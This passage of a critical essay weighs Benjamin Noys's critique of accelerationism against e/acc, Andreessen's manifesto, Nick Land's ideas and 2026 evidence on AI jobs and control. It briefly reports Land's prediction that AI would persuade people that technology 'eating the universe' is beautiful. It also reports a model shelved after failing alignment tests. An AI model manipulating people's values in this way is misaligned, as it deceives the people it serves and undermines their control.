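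Ricardo's principle suggests that humans could find something to do as long as AI capacity is scarce, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. If a company can cheaply add another AI system to do a job, it won't pay a person much more than the system costs, and that may be less than the person needs to live on. Andreessen points out that in 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. This is good evidence about technologies that replaced some human skills and left people with others to sell, but weaker evidence about a technology he calls a "universal problem solver".

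He argues that slowing AI would cost lives, because AI could prevent many deaths, including those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. If an AI that would have prevented a death is never built, he calls that death "a form of murder".

People do die when a useful medicine is delayed, and those who propose delays should count these deaths. But they should also count the deaths that a delay prevents, and Andreessen doesn't. He lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, and offers no estimate of how dangerous AI might be. Calling deaths from delay murder also treats failing to save someone as equivalent to killing them. By that standard, an investor who caused deaths by releasing a system too early would be at least as guilty.

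### Is e/acc Land's heir?

Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of "patron saints" that includes Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, as well as Adam Smith and the Futurist Marinetti. In the Mother Jones article *Merchants of Death*, Breland traces e/acc to Land's writings but says its current proponents distance themselves from him. Andreessen, however, has called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to the New Yorker profile *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026).

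Lê thinks the technologists have misread Land. In his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), he argues that accelerationism began as "one man's ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". In Lê's account, Land's lasting aim is to attack human narcissism, the belief that reality revolves around us. Land was interested in capitalism because it might produce a superintelligence that would make our own intelligence look limited and accidental. Lê says humans can contribute to the future Land wants only by getting out of the way. He writes that Land's ideas have reached politics and the technology industry "in distorted and partial forms", a passage that Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes.

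This is convincing about Andreessen, whose machine exists to serve people. It is less convincing about the e/acc notes, which Lê does not discuss when he characterises the movement. In them, Beff Jezos and bayeslord also attack human self-importance. They call a strict focus on transhumanism "awfully anthropocentric" and expect people to come to see it as they now see the belief that the sun goes round the earth. They differ from Land mainly because they still think the process achieves something worthwhile, the spread of consciousness, whereas Land calls the process nihilistic.

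Colquhoun, who still identifies as an accelerationist, instead dismisses e/acc as "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism" in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). Earlier accelerationists wanted a revolution. Mark Fisher, for example, wanted to accelerate the processes that capitalism "cannot but obstruct", such as desires it creates and can't satisfy. Colquhoun quotes the technology executive Garry Tan, who objected to a video that linked e/acc with social collapse. Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as nonpartisan, with technological optimism at its core. Colquhoun took this as confirmation that e/acc was a "centrist accelerationism".

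Colquhoun also discussed the manifesto with the hosts of the podcast Acid Horizon. According to the episode description, the manifesto "fails to understand its own influences". Andreessen may simply have taken what he found useful, as Land did with Deleuze and Guattari. When Lê asked whether they had really been in favour of capitalism, Land said that he didn't care what they wanted and that they had "absolutely zero authority" for him. Selective borrowing isn't a fault in itself. The better criticism is that Andreessen credits Land with the techno-capital machine and describes it as an engine of abundance, but doesn't tell readers that Land expects it to dispose of humans.

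Andreessen returned to the subject in a conversation with James Ellis for the Hermitix podcast, which a16z posted in August 2025. The firm's summary of Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, begins with the "thermodynamic roots" of e/acc and describes AI as "best understood as code". Like Verdon, the summary traces the movement's origins to physics, and its picture of AI is much tamer than Land's invader from the future. Two months later, however, the firm posted Dell, Boyle and colleagues (2025), *Monitoring the Situation #3*, which included a discussion of Land as "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher".

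Land does not judge e/acc by name in his conversations with Lê, Compact or The Spectator. He told Compact in 2025 that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the technology industry and had no regular contact with anyone there. His other remarks suggest that he would see e/acc's supporters as allies who are wrong about where they are going. When he and Lê discussed communists who want to speed capitalism up because they think it will abolish work, Land said that anyone who recommends acceleration is his "brother", wherever they expect it to lead. He also agreed that AI safety and anti-capitalism are at least "strongly analogous". If capitalism is an artificial intelligence, regulating it is an attempt to make an AI friendly. He and e/acc therefore share many opponents.

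Land does not share e/acc's optimism. In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, published by The Spectator in October 2025, he said "The acceleration isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". Andreessen, by contrast, writes that growth is progress. Land added that people can't command the process and can only move with it. This is close to Verdon's advice to follow the will of the universe, but hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that people are the masters of technology.

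The New Yorker profile describes a party for Land in San Francisco, where many guests said they worked for AI companies. The musician Grimes asked him whether people could direct the machines towards human ends or AI would eat the universe. Land replied that the loop between commerce and technology drives history and uses human desire as a vessel. He predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

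## How well Noys's arguments fit e/acc and the AI boom

Noys wrote against people who wanted a way out of capitalism, which supporters of e/acc do not want. Even in his 2025 preface, Noys first defines accelerationism as a movement that wants "to punch through to a postcapitalist future". E/acc does not fit that definition, though he later counts it as right-wing accelerationism.

Except for a few remarks in his preface, the following applications of Noys's five arguments to e/acc and Andreessen are inferences from his work.

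### Argument 1: e/acc needs no way out

Noys's first argument was that total immersion in capital leaves radicals without a strategy of their own. This is a problem for someone who wants to overthrow capitalism, which Andreessen does not. He calls markets "the ultimate infinite game", borrowing James Carse's term for a game that people play in order to keep playing. Land can dismiss the argument too, since he writes that capital "revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could".

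The argument still applies to anyone who treats the growth of a process as its own justification, as Verdon sometimes does. It is weaker against Andreessen, who offers outside measures, such as falling prices and rising wages, and says he believes in "testing ideas empirically". But he also says that there is no material problem, even one caused by technology, "that cannot be solved with more technology". No evidence could count against this claim, since any unsolved problem could be explained by saying that the right technology had not arrived yet.

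### Argument 2: the boom is more than an image

Noys also argued that capitalism was slower than it looked. This was a problem for left accelerationists, who wanted to take over capitalism and needed it to be dynamic. Andreessen, however, can use the same claim to argue for e/acc. He writes, "Our enemy is stagnation", and blames bureaucracy and excessive caution, above all for the failure to build more nuclear power stations. Noys blames falling returns on investment, and the two also disagree about the cure.

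The AI boom also makes the original claim harder to defend. The theorist McKenzie Wark, reviewing the book in *The Drone of Minerva* (Public Seminar, 2014), called the passage from Gopal Balakrishnan that Noys relied on "ridiculous nonsense". Wark thought Balakrishnan had noticed products such as mobile phones but missed the new means of production behind them, in which a "vectoral class" gains power over the economy by controlling information. The criticism has held up well, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and that is hard to dismiss as an image of dynamism.

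AI-written code is also the hardest test of Noys's other claim, that capital cannot produce more capital without people. An AI system that helps to build its successor comes closer to "self-engendering production" than anything in his book. But this process still needs chips, electricity, land and customers. People who imagine technology moving by itself tend to overlook its need for energy. Fillip's *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* puts Noys's phrase beside Wark's point that the forces of production "are also energy systems".

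Andreessen names intelligence and energy as the two "cornerstone resources" of his machine. Building the power stations it needs usually requires somebody's permission, so Noys's claim still applies to AI, with a change he has not made himself. He stressed capital's dependence on workers, but if AI takes over more of the work, capital's dependence on land, power and permits may give the public more leverage than its dependence on labour does.

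### Argument 3: work, wages and the body

Noys accused accelerationists of turning the misery of work into *jouissance*, but Andreessen's manifesto has no figure like Lyotard's ecstatic miner. Andreessen thinks work is good for people in the ordinary way, because they were meant "to be useful, to be productive, to be proud". He says a universal basic income would turn them into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

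This exposes Andreessen to the economic half of Noys's argument. In *Malign Velocities* Noys says that society expects more of work than it can provide, because capitalism will abandon any particular form of labour when markets change. Someone whose income and pride both depend on a job can lose both at once. Andreessen accepts a welfare system that protects "the vulnerable", but he expects AI to leave few people needing it. He argues that AI should raise wages, which he says 300 years of history prove, and that because human wants are infinite, "job growth can continue forever".

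The 2026 evidence on AI and jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

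One plausible reading is that employers are hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff. AI may not be the only cause, since occupations exposed to AI could differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. Andreessen could fairly reply that he promised high overall employment, which neither study contradicts. But high overall employment is little help to someone who cannot get a first job, and 300 years of rising wages do not show how long that person will have to wait for one.

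Noys called accelerationism a "postgraduate disorder", and the studies find the clearest effects among people of about postgraduate age. He did not predict this, and the evidence does not support a claim as strong as his phrase "impossible labor". He also does not assume that such people will organise against AI companies. Drawing on Franco Barchiesi's study of South African workers, he warns that insecure work is as likely to turn people against immigrants and welfare claimants.

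The other half of Noys's argument concerns the wish to merge with the machine, which he sees again in e/acc's hope of transcending "the meat". This half fits Verdon better than Andreessen. Near the end of *Malign Velocities*, Noys discusses an H. P. Lovecraft story in which a human brain in a metal cylinder can travel through space and its owner reports that "All transitions are painless". Verdon's hope that intelligence will leave biology behind and spread to the stars is similar. But Verdon justifies this hope in terms of energy, and he doesn't say that bodies are disgusting or that work hurts, so his case gives little support to Noys's explanation of the fantasy as an escape from labour.

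Andreessen wants many more people, at least 50 billion. He writes that people form "symbiotic relationships with machines", but his examples of the result are companies and networks, so most office workers have already merged with machines in this sense.

### Argument 4: e/acc knows who acts

Noys complained that left accelerationists such as Williams and Srnicek could not say who would carry out their plans. This does not apply to Andreessen, who addresses founders, engineers and investors and is an investor himself. According to The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak, dangerous philosophy*, his firm has invested in companies including Facebook and Twitter, and he once described his approach as "funding imperial, will-to-power people".

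Noys's complaint about nostalgia applies better. Andreessen says that people glorified technology for hundreds of years "until recently", and he wants them to do so again. One of his lost futures is Project Independence, President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000. It has much the same role in his manifesto as the old space programmes have in Williams and Srnicek's. Still, an old plan can be a good one, so a critic would have to discuss reactors themselves to show that Andreessen is wrong about nuclear power.

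### Argument 5: what Andreessen takes from Marinetti and Nietzsche

The fifth argument, that accelerationists turn technology into myth, has the most direct textual evidence. Under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", Andreessen paraphrases what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place". He writes that "Beauty exists only in struggle", that every masterpiece has an aggressive character, and that technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown".

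The passage closely paraphrases the seventh point of Marinetti's 1909 Futurist manifesto. The main change is that Andreessen replaces poetry with technology. He doesn't name Marinetti in the passage, but he includes him among the 56 "patron saints" listed at the end of his own manifesto.

Replacing poetry with technology makes the sentence more worrying, because a poem can assault the unknown without hurting anyone, but a technology may hurt people in its way. That did not trouble Marinetti, who two points later glorified war as "the only hygiene of the world" and elsewhere promised that the wheels of civilisation would crush the "weak and sick". In 1941 he was still celebrating the day in 1919 when Futurists, war veterans and early Fascists attacked a left-wing rally in Milan.

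Andreessen shares some of the Futurists' tone. He calls humans "the apex predator" and writes, "We are not victims, we are conquerors." But his aims are very different from theirs. He wants to make everyone rich, says technology is indifferent to race and sex, and wants liberal democracies to be strong. Quoting Marinetti approvingly is poor judgement, but it doesn't make Andreessen a fascist. Noys himself wrote in 2014 that he did not want to use the Futurists "to convict accelerationism in advance".

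Myth in Noys's sense has two elements: technology becomes a force with a destiny, and the people who control it drop out of view. These elements don't fit Andreessen equally well. He mostly rejects the idea that technology has a destiny, quoting the physicist David Deutsch's statement that the future is "open, not predetermined" and insisting that people will remain masters of technology.

The second element fits better. Andreessen writes, "All the machines work for us", but his "us" includes the investor who owns a machine, the customer who pays to use it and the worker it replaces. These people may want different things from it. Noys has not discussed the passage, but he objects to this kind of omission in Futurism.

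Andreessen could answer that customers are in control, because they can take their money elsewhere. He says that markets "prevent monopolies and cartels". This answer is testable, but it is least convincing in industries where very few companies can afford to compete, and frontier AI may be one of them.

Nietzsche is another of the patron saints. Andreessen quotes at length his description of the Last Man, who wants comfort and avoids all risk, and says "Our enemy is… that." He also says that people who fear technology suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for a bitterness that distorts people's values. Noys now gives Nietzsche a much larger role in accelerationism, and these passages support that view better than any evidence he has offered. But Andreessen also says he believes in the scientific method and "enlightenment values", and his list includes Bertrand Russell, who detested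 Nietzsche. So although the passages show that Andreessen has adopted Nietzsche's heroes and villains, they aren't evidence that he has given up on reason.

Andreessen's charge of *ressentiment* resembles one that Land made earlier, when he called the outlook of capitalism's critics "transcendental miserablism". Noys replied that accelerationists are miserable too and merely call their misery enjoyment. This reply doesn't work against Andreessen, who is not celebrating misery. It is enough to reply that a bitter critic can still be right. The same applies to Noys's remark about postgraduates, which he insisted was not "mere name calling". Accelerationists could be right about technology even if they are anxious about their careers.

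### Can anyone control AI development?

Noys's objection to myth matters most if people could control AI but have stopped believing that they can. In 2020 he thought that people could no longer imagine regulating technology. American voters have since shown that they can imagine it. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states on 3 November. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026).

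These votes show that people can block particular data centers, though a company that loses a vote in one town can try another. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Restricting where companies build data centers is also much less than deciding what AI should be for, the kind of control Noys has in mind.

A company can also decide not to release a model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. So competition does not make every release inevitable. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself,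 so the episode is evidence of control by a developer, not by the public.

There is also strong evidence of momentum. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company with such commitments has to sell a great deal of AI to meet them, which makes slowing down expensive. Few rivals could commit as much, so this also counts against Andreessen's confidence that competition will keep sellers in check.

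The AI boom's momentum comes from contracts that identifiable people chose to sign, which fits Noys's argument in one way but also limits what he can conclude. People can make a process very hard to stop without any of them believing it is destined. The contracts also remain in force after a critic points out that people created that momentum.

If AI-written code shortens the gap between one model and the next, legislators have less time to understand each one. In *A Marxist heresy?*, Cunningham discusses the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's argument that financial and information markets now move too fast for democratic decisions. Rosa concludes that progressives mostly find themselves "on the side of deceleration", because they want political control of the economy and negotiation takes time.

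This is awkward for Noys, who wants democratic control and does not recommend slowing down. He could say that delay would be only a side effect of control. But he would still have to accept the delay, so the techno-optimists' question about what people would lose from it applies to him too.

### The best replies to Noys

The techno-optimists' strongest point is that interrupting technological development would deprive people of its benefits. Anyone who proposes to interrupt it should explain what people would lose. Andreessen lists the Green Revolution in agriculture, electric light, heating and vaccines. Noys says very little about such gains, though some Marxists say more. Cunningham quotes the geographer David Harvey, who credits capitalism with "serious progress in feeding the world, albeit unevenly" and warns against demolishing its structures too readily.

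Not all of Andreessen's examples favour free markets, however. Governments and charitable foundations did much to bring about the Green Revolution, and Project Independence was a presidential plan. His examples are better evidence that technology improves lives than that it does so best without state intervention.

A second reply is that nobody could apply the brakes even if they wanted to. Wark puts a version of this to Noys from the left, calling his demand for an interruption a platitude that everyone can probably agree with and asking, "But how?"

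Wark then returns to the Tay Bridge disaster, the source of Noys's image of the emergency brake. An inquiry followed the collapse. The design was flawed, the physics of the time had gaps, and the builders may have taken short cuts. Engineers learned to build better bridges. Wark argues that the way forward was through civil, political and above all technical practices, and that people have to rebuild the system "while the train is running".

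This is a good objection to treating the brake as a complete politics, but a weaker one to ever braking. An inquiry would have been no use to the driver of the second locomotive, who had to stop before he reached the gap. Engineers could learn from the Tay Bridge because the damage was limited to one bridge and one train. If an AI failure could be far larger, people would need some way to stop without waiting for an inquiry. Bohrer (2022), in *The Speed of Crisis*, likewise prefers Benjamin's emergency brake to a general politics of slowing down, though as an answer to accelerationism as a whole, including its white supremacist forms.

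Wark also finds a contradiction in Noys's call to restore friction between people and machines, because if smooth integration is only a fantasy, the friction must still be there. But Noys asked for a restoration of "the *sense* of friction", so he can say that the friction never went away and people have stopped noticing it.

The complaint that Noys has no programme for governing technology is harder to answer. His closest proposal is decommodification, which would make people less dependent on wages. Noys has not applied this idea to AI. It would protect a young person who could not find a first job, but it would not determine which models a company may release or who may inspect them. Andreessen could add that public services cost money and that he is proposing a way to pay for them.

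Noys could adopt much of Wark's answer without giving up his own. He could support a public inquiry with the power to halt a project, which would serve as his brake, and to change the rules for the next one, which would serve as Wark's better bridge. He would then have to say who should run the inquiry and how it could bind companies that are free to build elsewhere.
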